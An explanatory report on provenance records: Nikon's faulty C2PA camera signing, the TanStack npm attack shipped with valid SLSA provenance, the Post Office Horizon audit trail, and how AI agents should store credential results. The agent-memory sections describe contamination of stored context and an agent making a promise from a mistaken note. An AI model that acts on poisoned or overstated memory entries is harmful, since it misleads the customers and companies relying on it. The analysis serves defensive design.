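The signing camera had photographed only the inside of its lens cap, but it signed the result. The online verifier run by the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that Adobe and others founded in 2019, accepted it.

A real camera had photographed the graphic, but Horshack then did the same with a picture that no camera had taken, as he described in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*. He wrote software that encodes an ordinary image in Nikon's raw format, used Google's Gemini to generate a picture of a pug flying a passenger jet, and inserted the encoded picture into a raw file from the second camera. The signing camera processed this file like the first one, and the verifier accepted the result too. The picture came out in two tones because Horshack had not yet written a full colour conversion.

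Horshack did not break any cryptography, and said so himself. Every check that the validator made gave the correct result:

| Question about the pug picture | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is the credential well-formed? | Yes |
| Is this the file that the camera signed? | Yes |
| Did a Z6 III with a certificate sign it? | Yes |
| Was the certificate in force? | Yes at first; Nikon revoked it later |
| Did that camera take the picture? | No, and the validator has no way to check |

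The specification already has a category for what the camera made, a "composed asset", which is built from several parts, such as one image superimposed on another. If the camera had listed the imported raw file as an ingredient without a credential, a careful viewer would have had a reason to doubt the picture. PetaPixel suggested two other remedies. The camera could refuse unsigned files in this mode, or it could stop signing multiple exposures, as Horshack also proposed. All three remedies change what the camera can attest to without changing the signature scheme.

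C2PA distinguishes its specification from the products that implement it, so in its view the fault was Nikon's. This is fair to the specification but doesn't much help someone looking at a signed picture, who has to rely on both the specification and the product. A column in heise's *Photo news* proposed that the companies behind the standard test each other's new firmware for such gaps, even if that delays launches. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), which faults the specifications themselves, advises against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. The Nikon case supports that advice for now, though a flaw in one camera's firmware can't show that the specifications are unsound.

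### Revoking the certificates

Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. Its notice, reprinted in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025), gave no details. Later that month, Nikon emailed registered users to say that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch and that the credentials on their pictures could no longer serve as proof of provenance.

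The revocation covered genuine photographs as well as Horshack's. Presumably Nikon had no reliable way to tell them apart, since a picture made with the trick had a valid signature, like any other.

False pictures could still pass as authentic after the revocation, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* explains. Suspending the service only stopped new users from installing certificates. A camera that already had one could keep signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud service, which removed the certificate, so anyone who wanted to misuse the camera could simply keep it offline. Nikon's manual page *New Setup Menu Item* warns that an offline camera continues to show a revoked certificate as valid.

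The larger gap was in the validators. C2PA's software could check for revoked certificates, but the available tools didn't do so by default. When Horshack forced the check, his pictures correctly failed. He asked the developers of c2patool, a widely available validator, to make the check automatic. In the library code in Docs.rs' *c2pa 0.85.2*, an online lookup depends on a policy setting, so two programs built on the same library can reach different verdicts on the same picture.

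According to heise, Nikon switched off verification for all its cameras in its own online systems, but other sites kept accepting the false images. Nikon had no control over those sites' tools.

Cameras often work without an internet connection, which makes revocation harder. C2PA recommends that a credential include a statement from the certification authority that the certificate was in good standing when the camera signed. An offline camera can't fetch that statement, so the specification lets software add it later. According to a comment in validator code from Google, a credential counts as not revoked if at least one of these statements is "good".

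The rule works well for a stolen key, because pictures from before the theft stay valid, but it works badly for Nikon's camera, which was faulty from the first day. A false picture signed on 1 September could carry a genuine "good" statement from that date, when nobody at Nikon knew about the flaw. This did not keep Horshack's pictures valid, but a validator that follows the rule could accept others like them.

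Nikon promised to announce when the service resumed, but it seems to have made no such announcement by early December 2026. A page on Nikon's Australian website describes the service without mentioning the suspension. This is weak evidence of the service's status because the page may be out of date. The latest date on it is 10 September 2025, and the Z6 III's product page on another of Nikon's Australian sites lists the August 2025 firmware as "available soon".

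The practical damage was probably small. Few people used credentials at the time, and weeks passed before the extent of the problem was widely known.

### Real photographs that mislead

A camera without such a flaw can also produce a misleading picture with a valid credential. The simplest way is to photograph a screen. The camera did take the picture at the recorded time, and every assertion in the credential can be correct.

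According to the column in heise, this does not defeat the system, because a credential can also record who took the picture, where and when. Few people will believe a photograph of the US president taken from a monitor and published by an unknown person in a small German town, but many will believe one taken in front of the White House and published by a well-known agency photographer. The argument is sound, but it depends on what the viewer knows about the photographer.

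Some manufacturers now try to detect screens. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, for example, checks that the subject was three-dimensional and not a flat image on a display. Apple took a different approach with Reference Image, a camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that the phone signs the pixel data at the sensor, and Apple's cloud service then develops the picture under Apple's own signature. This would probably have stopped Horshack, because the pug image didn't come from the sensor of the camera that signed it. But it doesn't stop someone from pointing the phone at a screen, as developers on Hacker News and Reddit objected.

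Neither approach can detect staging. Actors lying in a street are three-dimensional, and light from them reaches the sensor in the usual way.

A false caption can also mislead viewers when nobody has tampered with the file. Suppose someone posts a genuine picture of the flooded street a year later and presents it as this week's news. A trusted timestamp in the credential would show that the picture is old. If the caption names the wrong town, the credential helps only if the camera recorded its location and the viewer checks it.

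### Honest photographs without a credential

Many authentic pictures have no credential. Websites routinely resize or reformat images, and according to Fastly's *C2PA support enhancements available for all Image Optimizer customers*, this can remove the credential. Fastly, which delivers web content for other companies, now offers to keep the credential through these changes, using the newer version 2.4 of the specification.

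C2PA also has a method for recovering lost credentials. Software can use an invisible watermark or a fingerprint that survives small changes to find a picture's manifest in an online store. Heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* reports that Nikon has been developing its own watermark with the news agency Agence France-Presse but has given no timetable.

Other pictures never had a credential. The Z6 III adds one only in its standard tone mode, and Nikon's own editing apps could not add a record of their edits. Photographers who used the service honestly in its first weeks had invalid credentials because of a flaw they did not cause.

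A missing credential is therefore poor evidence of forgery. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 percent of the pictures an agency receives are honest, that 5 percent of honest pictures have a valid credential, and that 1 percent of dishonest ones do. Without a credential, the chance that a picture is honest drops only from 90 to 89.6 percent:

(0.90 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.99) ≈ 0.896

With a credential, it rises to about 97.8 percent:

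(0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.01) ≈ 0.978

So a credential can be evidence that a picture is honest, as long as forgers rarely get one. That can change quickly. If forgers learned Horshack's trick and used it on half of their pictures, a picture with a credential would have only a 47 percent chance of being honest. The validator would report the same result as before, so a viewer who had learned to trust credentials would have no sign that they had become less reliable.

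### How people read such labels

The arithmetic describes how much a credential should change a viewer's belief, but how much labels actually change people's beliefs requires separate evidence, some of which comes from labels on text.

People can treat a label about where content came from as evidence of whether it is accurate. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Altay and Gilardi (2024) in which labelling news headlines as AI-generated made readers think they were less accurate, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them.

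General warnings seem to have less effect when people are relying on specific content. Spearing and colleagues (2025), whom Zhang and colleagues also cite, found that warning people that AI makes mistakes lowered their overall trust in the system but did not reduce their reliance on the misleading articles they then read.

Zhang and colleagues ran their own experiment, in which 81 people each judged true and fabricated summaries under several conditions. With no label, participants could not tell them apart. They rated the fabricated summaries 6.28 on average and the true ones 5.78, a difference that could easily be chance. In another condition, an indicator showed how many of a text's statements had supporting evidence. With it, true summaries scored 4.15 points higher than fabricated ones, a very large effect.

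The indicator in that experiment was always right because the researchers set it by hand, giving true summaries the highest value and fabricated ones none. They also built a working version that searches the web for supporting evidence and checks whether a model answers consistently when asked repeatedly. They tested it on 200 AI-written answers, 41 of them false. Given one false and one correct answer at random, the score would rank the false one as more doubtful about 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance. The count of supporting evidence alone did no better than chance, partly because many web pages support popular misconceptions.

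The two results suggest a risk of false authority. People changed their beliefs a lot in response to an indicator, but the version that software could produce justified very little of that change. The results don't establish whether viewers respond as strongly to a Content Credential on a photograph, because a camera credential concerns a file's history and Zhang and colleagues' indicator concerned support for its statements. The headline experiments give some reason to expect viewers to confuse the two.

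### What an agent should store

An agent that reads a file with Content Credentials has to record the result as a memory entry, and the wording of that entry determines how later sessions can use it.

Suppose an insurance company's agent receives a photograph of a flooded shop, with a valid credential from a Z6 III dated 3 March. The agent could store "the claimant's shop flooded on 3 March", but the photograph and credential don't establish that the camera took the picture, that the date is right, that the shop is the claimant's, or that the water came from a flood.

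A better entry would be "the signer of this file asserted that a Nikon Z6 III took it on 3 March". Like the qualified note about the enterprise plan in the discussion of Wright's ledger, this stays true whatever anyone discovers later. To be useful, it needs some details:

| Field | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| File | Hash of the photograph | Ties the entry to this exact file |
| Signer | Certificate number and issuing authority | Lets the company find the entry if someone revokes the certificate |
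| Assertion | "Created" by a Nikon Z6 III on 3 March | Keeps the signer's statement apart from the agent's reading of it |
| Ingredients | None listed | Shows whether the file declares other images as parts |
| Checks made | Validator and version, trust list and version, revocation looked up online | Explains why another tool might disagree |
| Date of the check | 5 March | Marks a result that may since have changed |

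Version 2.3 of the specification already supports part of this. Software that makes a credential can now declare which version of the specification it used and which trust list it used to check the ingredients.

The agent's interpretation, "the picture appears to show a shop under about 30 centimetres of water", belongs in a separate entry that points to this one. The agent may misjudge what it sees, and the signature on the photograph doesn't prevent that. If the file has no credential, the entry should be "no credential found" rather than "unverified picture", which a later session could easily read as an accusation.

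When a manufacturer revokes its certificates, the fuller entry lets the company search its agent's memory for every file signed under them and rerun the checks, this time with the revocation lookup switched on. If the agent stored only "the claimant's shop flooded on 3 March", nothing connects that sentence to a camera, and the agent will go on using it.

The company still has to decide whether to pay. It could accept a valid credential alone for a claim of a few hundred dollars. For a larger claim, it could also require evidence about the flood that did not come from the claimant's camera, such as a weather record for that street or a visit from an adjuster.

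## The TanStack packages: malicious software with valid provenance

Build provenance is the software counterpart to Content Credentials. When an automated system builds a package from a project's source code, it can attach a signed record of how it did so. In the TanStack case, from May 2026, malicious packages carried accurate signed records, whereas the Nikon camera had signed pictures it had not taken.

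### What the record is for

npm is the main public registry for JavaScript packages, the ready-made pieces of code that developers build into their own programs. The source code of a package is often public, but the file on npm is separate from it, and a developer can't easily tell whether one came from the other. GitHub, which owns npm, added provenance so that developers could trace a package back to the exact version of the source behind it. GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) compares this to an art historian tracing the owners of a painting.

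The record follows the SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specification and describes what went into a build, which platform ran it and which run produced the package. SLSA defines the record so that users can compare a build with what they expected and others can repeat it. VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations* explains that the record sits inside an in-toto statement, a standard format that binds it to the hash of the package file.

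A service called Sigstore handles the signing, so the project doesn't have to guard a permanent secret key. GitHub gives the build a short-lived token that identifies it. According to npm, Sigstore checks this token, issues a signing certificate that contains the build's details, and records it in a public, tamper-evident log.

SLSA's *Build* describes the protection each level gives. Level 1 requires only a record of how the build ran, which helps catch mistakes. At Level 2, a hosted platform generates and signs the record, which protects against tampering after the build. Level 3 requires a hardened platform and protects against tampering during the build.

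According to the record on a TanStack package, a machine hosted by GitHub produced that exact file while running the release workflow from the main branch of the TanStack/router repository. (A workflow is a script of automated steps, such as testing and publishing.) The record doesn't cover what the file does when someone installs it.

### Six minutes on 11 May

TanStack is a collection of open-source libraries for building web applications. Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC on 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions across 42 of its packages, two per package. The attacker had run code inside the project's release pipeline and used the pipeline's credentials to publish them. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), the official security advisory, notes that the publishing workflow was unmodified.

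Anyone who installed one of these versions also ran a program that stole passwords and keys. The malware used stolen credentials to infect other projects and spread to more than 170 packages, according to SLSA (2026). Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was among the companies affected. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that the intruders got into the company's GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems.

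TanStack had no alarm of its own for unexpected releases. Ashish Kurmi of StepSecurity, a security firm that automatically scans new npm packages, warned it. Kurmi (2026), in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, reports that the firm's scanner flagged the new versions within minutes. TanStack's *Postmortem* states that an outside researcher detected them within 20 minutes, but its timeline puts the public report at about 19:50, half an hour after the first malicious release. The *Postmortem* also names two different people as the finder. The public report, *Several npm latest releases are compromised* (ashishkurmi, 2026), was posted under Kurmi's account name.

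The first report listed 14 of the 42 packages. By about 21:00 the maintainers had scanned all 295 TanStack packages and knew the full extent. According to the postmortem, they were also lucky, because the malware broke the project's tests and made the attack easy to notice. A more careful attacker could have kept publishing unnoticed for hours.

### An accurate record, field by field

Kurmi reproduces the provenance from one of the malicious versions. The table adds the file hash that every in-toto statement contains.

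| Field | Content | Was it accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Hash of the package file | Yes, the file on npm was the one the record covered |
| Build type | A GitHub Actions workflow | Yes |
| Repository and branch | TanStack/router, main | Yes, this was the real project and not a copy |
| Workflow | The project's release file | Yes, and nobody had edited it |
| Builder | A machine hosted by GitHub | Yes |
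| Invocation | Run 25691781302, first attempt | Yes, the package came out of this run |

The attacker's code requested the signature. The record was still accurate, because the code ran inside the real pipeline and used its token. Similarly, the agent in the MemLineage section put its valid signature on a summary of a stranger's forum post.

The provenance record was incomplete. Below Level 3, SLSA requires only a best effort at listing the outside influences on a build, and even at Level 3 it requires only a best effort at listing dependencies. The format also has no field for whether the run succeeded, and this run failed because its tests did not pass. The workflow therefore skipped its publishing step, but new packages still appeared on npm.

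In each of the two runs, the malicious packages reached npm a few seconds before GitHub marked the run as failed. Anyone who looked up the run a minute later could have seen that a failed run had published software. The SLSA project points out that the standard verification tools don't check a run's outcome, and that an alert for failed runs that publish packages would have exposed the attack within minutes.

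### Did provenance fail?

Endor Labs, a security company, titled a section of its analysis "Why provenance failed to protect users". Some promoters of provenance had promised that protection. Martin-Jones, in *Introducing npm package SLSA provenance support*, told users that they could verify a package's build integrity to make sure that malicious parties had not created the code or tampered with it, but users who relied on that promise in May would have installed malware.

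The other reading is that provenance worked as designed and people mistook it for a safety verdict. npm's *Generating provenance statements* warns that provenance doesn't guarantee that a package is free of malicious code, and describes it as a verifiable link to the source code and build instructions. Kurmi likewise concludes that provenance confirms which pipeline produced a package but not whether the pipeline behaved as intended. A draft of the SLSA specification also lists producers who set out to harm their own users as a threat that SLSA cannot directly address.

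The SLSA project has a stake in the second reading, but its response is fairly candid. The project says that valid provenance did not protect anyone from this attack. It also concedes that a stricter policy would not have helped users who checked only the attestation. A rule that accepts packages only from the expected builder, repository and workflow would have accepted these packages.

In its main defence, the SLSA project argues that a Level 3 build platform would have blocked this attack, because it must keep builds from influencing one another and from accessing the signing credentials. Kurmi and several others reported that the packages had valid Level 3 provenance, but npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. The provenance record doesn't include the level, so readers have to infer it from the builder's identity and can easily overestimate the guarantee.

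Level 2 provenance does stop some attacks. A stranger who uploads an impostor package under a plausible name can't produce provenance from the real project's repository. This protection is useful, but much narrower than a guarantee that the code is safe.

Level 3 also has a limit, because even a perfectly isolated platform will build malware that is already in the source code. A later attack, which Elastic Security Labs identified on 4 August 2026, illustrates this. Elastic's *Shai-Hulud strikes again* reports that attackers compromised the maintainer of keyv, a widely used storage library, and planted malicious code in the project's repository. The project's pipeline then built and published that code, and Zscaler reports that at least some of the packages, including keyv 6.0.0, had authentic provenance.

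SLSA now addresses that kind of attack with a separate Source Track, which records how each change entered the repository and whether it met the project's review rules. It probably would not have helped TanStack, because the changes maintainers merged that evening were genuine fixes.

The second reading therefore describes the attestation better, while the first is a fair complaint about how people had advertised it. It is harder to tell whether valid provenance made the malicious packages more believable. When TanStack published its postmortem, it did not yet know how many people had downloaded them, and developers often install updates automatically without checking provenance. The risk is greatest for a company whose software accepts any package with a valid attestation, because the attestation then replaces a human decision.

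### What the record gave investigators

Kurmi used the run number in the provenance to find the log of that run, and could see that a legitimate change had started it, the tests had failed and the normal publishing step had never happened. This pointed to code running inside the pipeline. Without the record, an investigator might first have suspected that someone had stolen a maintainer's password and uploaded the packages from elsewhere.

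A scanner that examined the packages themselves detected the problem. The provenance did not reveal it, since it looked the same on clean and malicious versions. Independent rebuilding, in which someone else builds the package from the same source on separate machines and compares the two files, would also have worked if the builds were reproducible, meaning that the same source always gives the same file. A clean rebuild would then not have matched the malicious TanStack packages.

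### Agent memory as a supply chain

The Agentic AI Foundation's *Your agent’s memory is a software supply chain*, published in August 2026, argues that an agent's stored context increasingly resembles software packages, with producers, versions, dependencies, trust levels and consumers. A note such as "always use the production database" can lead to action much as code does. The article describes tests by Shub Argha of Arcade.dev, in which a warning that stored context came from another agent cut one kind of contamination from 88.8 to 33.3 percent. The foundation considers this a large improvement but a terrible security boundary. It prefers a system that records who wrote each entry and when, detects stale entries, and applies stricter standards to entries used to authorise a production change than to those used to help write an explanation.

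The comparison works well for custody and origin. A hash can reveal changes to a note just as it can for a package. Provenance for the enterprise-plan note would accurately record that the support agent wrote this exact text in this session after reading this email thread. Including a session number would be as useful as including TanStack's run number. If the session had crashed or failed its own checks, later sessions could set aside its notes without judging their contents.

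Recalling a bad version is the most useful practice to borrow. At 23:59 UTC on the night of the attack, OSV's *MAL-2026-3495* (2026) listed one of the TanStack packages as malicious in a public database, so that companies could search their systems for it. But npm doesn't let a publisher withdraw a version that other packages depend on, so TanStack marked the bad versions as deprecated and had to wait for npm to remove the files. Removing the files also didn't undo the theft, so everyone who had installed a bad version had to replace the keys on that machine. Recalling the enterprise-plan note would likewise not undo the agent's promise to the customer.

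Memory entries are harder to find and remove than packages because agents reword them. Every copy of a package version is identical, so a name and a version number are enough to find it. The plan note may survive as half a sentence in a summary of the customer's account, and a search for the original text or its hash will miss it. The company would need something like MemLineage's graph to find it.

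Stored beliefs differ from packages when someone has to decide whether an entry is bad. StepSecurity's scanner could find the malware by examining the package, because the harmful instructions were in the file. The sentence "this customer is on the enterprise plan" reads the same whether it is true or false, so no scanner can tell which it is from the text alone.

A partial equivalent of rebuilding a package would be to have a second model read the same email thread, write its own note and compare the two. The second note might well record that the customer was only considering the enterprise plan, and the mismatch would expose the first agent's mistake. But if the customer had been wrong about her plan, both models would record her error, just as a rebuild of keyv from its poisoned source would have reproduced the malware. A developer can run a suspicious package in a sealed test environment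 and watch what it does, but to test the note, someone has to look at the billing record.

Notes also go out of date, whereas the code in a given version of a package stays the same, although people may find new flaws in it. The foundation's article suggests tying each note to the files that existed when the agent wrote it. That suits a coding agent, whose notes are often about files, because the software can flag a note as soon as the file changes. The support agent's note is about a customer's plan, so the equivalent would be to tie it to her billing record and flag it whenever that record changes.

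## The Post Office Horizon audit trail

If the customer in the support case disputes the note about her plan, the company can check its billing system. But the people who ran Britain's local post offices rarely had an independent record to cite when they disputed the figures in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. Horizon's supplier, Fujitsu, kept sealed copies of the system's transactions so that any tampering would show. The Post Office used data from those copies in court against people who said the figures were wrong.

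Subpostmasters, who run most branches as their own businesses, entered each sale and payment in Horizon, which calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. If a count found less, the Post Office usually held the subpostmaster responsible. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the 11 years before. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) refers only to "hundreds" of wrongful convictions. An Act of Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024.

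Two systems were called Horizon. The Post Office rolled out the first, old Horizon, between 1999 and 2002. It stored transactions on a hard disk at the counter, and messaging software called Riposte copied them to a data centre. Horizon Online replaced it between January and September 2010 and wrote transactions straight to a central database. Fujitsu engineer Gareth Jenkins notes in *Horizon Online Data Integrity* (2015) that the two systems produced their audit data with completely different technology. The safeguards in Horizon Online are therefore no evidence about a shortfall in 2005, when branches used old Horizon.

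### What the safeguards could detect

Suppose a customer pays £20 in cash for stamps. Horizon Online records one line for the stamps (−£20) and one for the cash (+£20). All the lines for one customer form a basket, which the counter sends to the data centre as a single message. Jenkins's document, which Fujitsu revised several times between 2011 and 2015, describes these protections:

| Protection | How it works | What it can detect |
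|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum baskets | The data centre rejects a basket whose lines don't add up to zero | A bug that drops or changes one line |
| All-or-nothing saving | The database saves the whole basket and its audit copy, or neither | A half-saved basket |
| Signature at the counter | The counter makes a new key at each log-on and signs a hash of every message | A change after the message left the counter |
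| Sequence numbers | The number rises by exactly one with each audit record from a counter | A missing or duplicated record |
| Seal | Software copies the day's records to files overnight, and the audit server stores a hash of each file | A change to a stored file |

When Fujitsu retrieved records for an investigation, it rechecked the seals, signatures and sequence numbers. The design had weaknesses, because the audit server held both the files and the hashes that sealed them, and it used MD5 and SHA-1, which are no longer considered secure. But none of the failures described below involved a forged hash.

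Suppose instead that a customer pays in £100 and the clerk types £1,000 by mistake. The basket contains −£1,000 for the deposit and +£1,000 for the cash, which add up to zero. The counter signs the basket, the sequence number is next in line and the seal is valid, but Horizon now shows £900 more cash than the till holds. A bug in the counter's software that changed both lines before signing would leave exactly the same record, so nobody could tell the two apart from the audit trail alone.

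In the document, Jenkins claims only that the audit trail is intact and that it matches what clerks entered at the counter. An earlier version, from 3 November 2011, also covered the central systems and the data they passed to the Post Office's own accounting software. On 21 November, Fujitsu restricted the scope to the audit trail and removed two sections. The signature still does not prove that the audit trail matches what clerks entered, because it covers the message that the counter sent, which may differ from the clerk's entry.

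The audit trail omitted some events that a subpostmaster would want to know about. If the data centre didn't respond and the counter tried again, the retry might appear in a separate event log, but not in the transaction audit. Horizon Online also kept no audit of the information it used to recover interrupted card and banking payments. Jenkins asserted that such errors, even if they affected integrity, were "rare enough to not be relevant".

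That may have been true of transactions as a whole, but a court sees only the branches with shortfalls. Suppose that in a network of 10,000 branches, a software fault causes a shortfall at 50 and theft causes one at another 50. The fault affects only 0.5 percent of branches, yet half of the subpostmasters with a shortfall are innocent.

### A shortfall behind intact seals

In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser's Horizon Issues judgment identified 29 bugs, errors and defects across the two Horizon systems. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024) later went through several of them with Paul Patterson, a director of Fujitsu. One was old Horizon's Callendar Square bug, named after a branch.

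A part of a program can lock data while using it so that other parts don't interfere. In old Horizon, Riposte sometimes failed to release the lock, and a second process waiting for the data timed out and reported an error. Restarting the counter often solved the problem without loss, but in some cases the system lost data while staff were moving cash or stock between stock units, the parts of a branch that Horizon accounts for separately.

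Suppose a clerk moves £500 from one till to another. If the system records the arrival but loses the removal, its total for the branch is £500 too high. The branch then shows a shortfall although no money has left the branch.

On Fujitsu's account, the audit record was probably incomplete in such a case. Old Horizon's audit trail copied the records that reached the data centre, so a record lost before then was never sealed. The seal on the remaining records would still have been valid. The evidence of the fault was in error messages at the counter, in Fujitsu's log of known errors, and in accounts whose receipts and payments didn't match. Fujitsu could report a mismatch to the Post Office, which could then send the branch a correction. But a subpostmaster who received no correction had little chance of finding the fault in the audit data.

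The problem dated back to at least September 2000. Fujitsu distributed a fix in March and April 2006, so the Post Office had relied on a system with this fault for more than five years.

Horizon Online's audit record could be correct without revealing errors in the accounts, because nobody used it to check them. The system kept three copies of the basket data. Fujitsu took evidence for court from the signed messages, while the branch's accounts came from separate tables of summaries. Jenkins asserted that Fujitsu could regenerate any report from the signed messages, since these also included the cash and stock figures from the start of each accounting period. But Fujitsu had no tools for doing so, and Jenkins mentioned the cost of developing them. Fujitsu also did not normally provide the opening figures as evidence. Recalculating the accounts could have exposed an error in how Horizon turned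 transactions into a balance, but not a wrong transaction that the counter had signed.

Clark and Wilson treated a stock count as a way to check the computer. In the Horizon prosecutions, the Post Office instead relied on the computer's figure and treated the count as evidence against the subpostmaster.

### Thirteen transactions at Apex Corner

In August 2023, the former subpostmaster of Apex Corner, a London branch, had a case before the Court of Appeal. The Post Office asked Fujitsu for the branch's transactions for several months, including March and April 2008, when the branch was still using the old version of Horizon. Fujitsu sent a spreadsheet for each month. The subpostmaster produced a report of Giro cheques dated 10 April 2008. It listed 13 transactions that were not in any of the spreadsheets.

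Gerald Barnes, a Fujitsu software developer, explained to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry what had happened:

1. In March 2008, a technical fault left the 13 transactions, and many others, stranded on a counter at the branch. They did not reach the central servers.
2. In April, Fujitsu's support staff discovered them and inserted them remotely, under the number of a counter that did not exist at Apex Corner.
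3. Software sealed the inserted records in April's audit files, although the transactions had March dates.
4. In 2023, Fujitsu searched March's files for March transactions and April's files for April transactions. It did not search April's files for March transactions.

Fujitsu routinely searched a few extra days of files in case some had arrived late, but these files had arrived a month late, so it decided to extend the search to three months. When Barnes ran a wider search, the 13 transactions appeared. The automatic check now reported gaps in the numbering of the inserted records, which he couldn't explain and called practically unheard of. The check had reported no problem in the original spreadsheets, so it flagged these records only after someone knew where to look.

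The Post Office received what looked like a full record of two months, and nothing in it showed that transactions were missing or that Fujitsu's staff had put some of the branch's transactions into the system themselves. Nobody had to alter a sealed file to make the record misleading in these ways, and a check of the seals would have passed.

Even with the full data, it would have been hard to tell who wrote each record. Barnes believed that support staff added ten to the ordinary counter number, but a large branch could have 20 real counters, so a reader could recognise the inserted records only by knowing how many counters Apex Corner had. Jenkins said in a witness statement that old Horizon gave each record a checksum. Like a hash, a checksum needs no secret key, so it doesn't show who wrote the record.

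*Post Office given 'unreliable' audit data in Court of Appeal case* (Payne, 2024) reports that Barnes called the spreadsheet "unreliable" in his written evidence. He also agreed that, without the Giro report, the error would very likely have gone unnoticed. Like a domain owner reading a certificate log, the subpostmaster knew what the record should contain. But most subpostmasters would have struggled to find the right piece of paper 15 years later.

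Remote insertion also happened at branches other than Apex Corner. Flora Page, representing a group of subpostmasters at the inquiry, read out a Fujitsu record about a tool that support staff used to insert end-of-day messages, normally for branches that had closed. These messages had apparently caused another program to fail. Page asked whether anyone could know how often inserted messages had caused other processes to fail silently, and Barnes supposed not.

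Fujitsu's 1999 contract required an audit trail so secure "that it cannot be altered or deleted". Patterson (2023), in *Third Corporate Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited*, lists several kinds of incident that may have affected the data, including duplicate transactions and mistakes by the staff who extracted it. In one incident, tapes at both of old Horizon's data centres failed, leaving a six-day gap in August 2000. Fujitsu noticed the gap only in May 2001, while answering a request from the Post Office's internal crime manager. A courier lost one of the tapes on its way to be examined, but Fujitsu eventually reduced the gap to one day by using other archives.

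Patterson counted about 2,400 requests for audit data since November 2002 but said that Fujitsu could not check whether every answer was reliable. For many requests, the original data no longer exists, because Fujitsu deleted audit data after 18 months until 2004 and after seven years from then until 2014, when it suspended the deletions. Its archive now goes back only to about June 2007, so nobody can repeat the checks on most of old Horizon's records.

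### From "unaltered" to "correct"

The inquiry also published a witness statement that Jenkins prepared for the case of Angela Sefton and Anne Nield. In it, he describes the seals, sequence numbers and double-entry bookkeeping of both systems, and attaches a document on the integrity of each. He also admits that if the network failed and then the terminal failed, there was a slight risk of old Horizon losing the transactions made between the two failures.

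Jenkins ended the statement with a much broader assurance, writing that he fully believed Horizon would "accurately record all data that is submitted to it and correctly account for it". The only exceptions he gave were wrong entries caused by human error, lack of training or fraud.

The seals and sequence numbers supported the claim that nobody had changed or removed the stored records. They didn't show that the programs that calculated a balance from those records worked correctly, and Jenkins's document on Horizon Online didn't cover that question. Yet a court that accepted the final assurance would have had to attribute a shortfall to either a mistake by the branch's staff or dishonesty.

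Jenkins added that the challenges in earlier cases had mostly been hypothetical, and that he had found no specific evidence for any of them in the data presented. His failure to find any was weak evidence that the software had worked, because a fault like Callendar Square would leave the audit data without the record that could have revealed it. Jenkins also knew of no successful court challenge to the system's integrity, but defendants who could not see Fujitsu's error logs were unlikely to mount one.

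It is harder to establish how judges and juries understood such assurances. The statement shows what an expert was prepared to tell a court, and its wording goes from describing unaltered records to describing correct accounts. It doesn't show whether a particular jury made the same connection, or whether the safeguards influenced the jury at all.

Courts could also trust a computer without hearing about seals. Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* (2026) reproduces a debate in which Lord Beamish, a long-time campaigner for the subpostmasters, described the trial of June Tooby. She had used Capture, an earlier accounting program that the Post Office distributed on floppy disks. Tooby defended herself and explained why she thought the computer was wrong, but according to Beamish, who had read the transcript, the judge would not listen.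 Unlike Horizon, Capture was not networked, so the judge was probably trusting computers in general rather than an audit trail.

### What the Post Office and Fujitsu could have disclosed

Another explanation for the convictions emphasises failures to investigate and disclose more than how courts interpreted integrity. On this view, the audit trail would have done little harm if the Post Office had investigated subpostmasters' complaints and told the defence what it and Fujitsu knew about faults.

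Patterson told the inquiry that from the start there were bugs "which were well known, to all parties". Fujitsu's log of known errors contained advice on the lock problem behind the Callendar Square bug. A defendant with that log could have asked whether the same problem had occurred at her branch, without challenging any of the seals on the audit trail.

The Post Office also knew what to ask for. In October 2005 it asked Fujitsu for three months of transactions from Marine Drive, the branch of Lee Castleton, whom it sued. It also asked for an analysis of helpdesk calls that might indicate faults. A second request, nine days later, did not mention the calls. Fujitsu sent the call logs and the transactions on CDs, but according to Patterson, Fujitsu apparently did not see how the Post Office shared the information with Castleton.

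Patterson now concedes in a statement that Fujitsu "cannot confirm" that the audit data alone let a postmaster tell whether Horizon was working correctly. The data consisted of details such as the user, time, product and amount. It was useful for finding out what a branch had recorded, but investigating a software fault also required the error logs and support calls.

When the Ministry of Justice opened its review of computer evidence in January 2025, the minister Sarah Sackman warned against a blanket "no questions asked" acceptance of the accuracy of digital evidence. In its call for evidence, the ministry also attributed the false evidence in the Horizon cases to software faults.

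The failures to investigate and disclose probably explain more of the convictions than the seals do, since the Tooby case shows that a court could dismiss a complaint about a computer even without the seals. But the two explanations overlap, because an investigator who assumes an intact record is correct has less reason to look for a bug, and a defendant can't easily ask for documents about a bug she has never heard of.

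### The presumption that computers work

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 restricted the use of computer evidence in England and Wales. Anyone relying on a computer document had to show there was no reasonable ground for thinking misuse had made it inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing the section, and Parliament did so in a 1999 Act.

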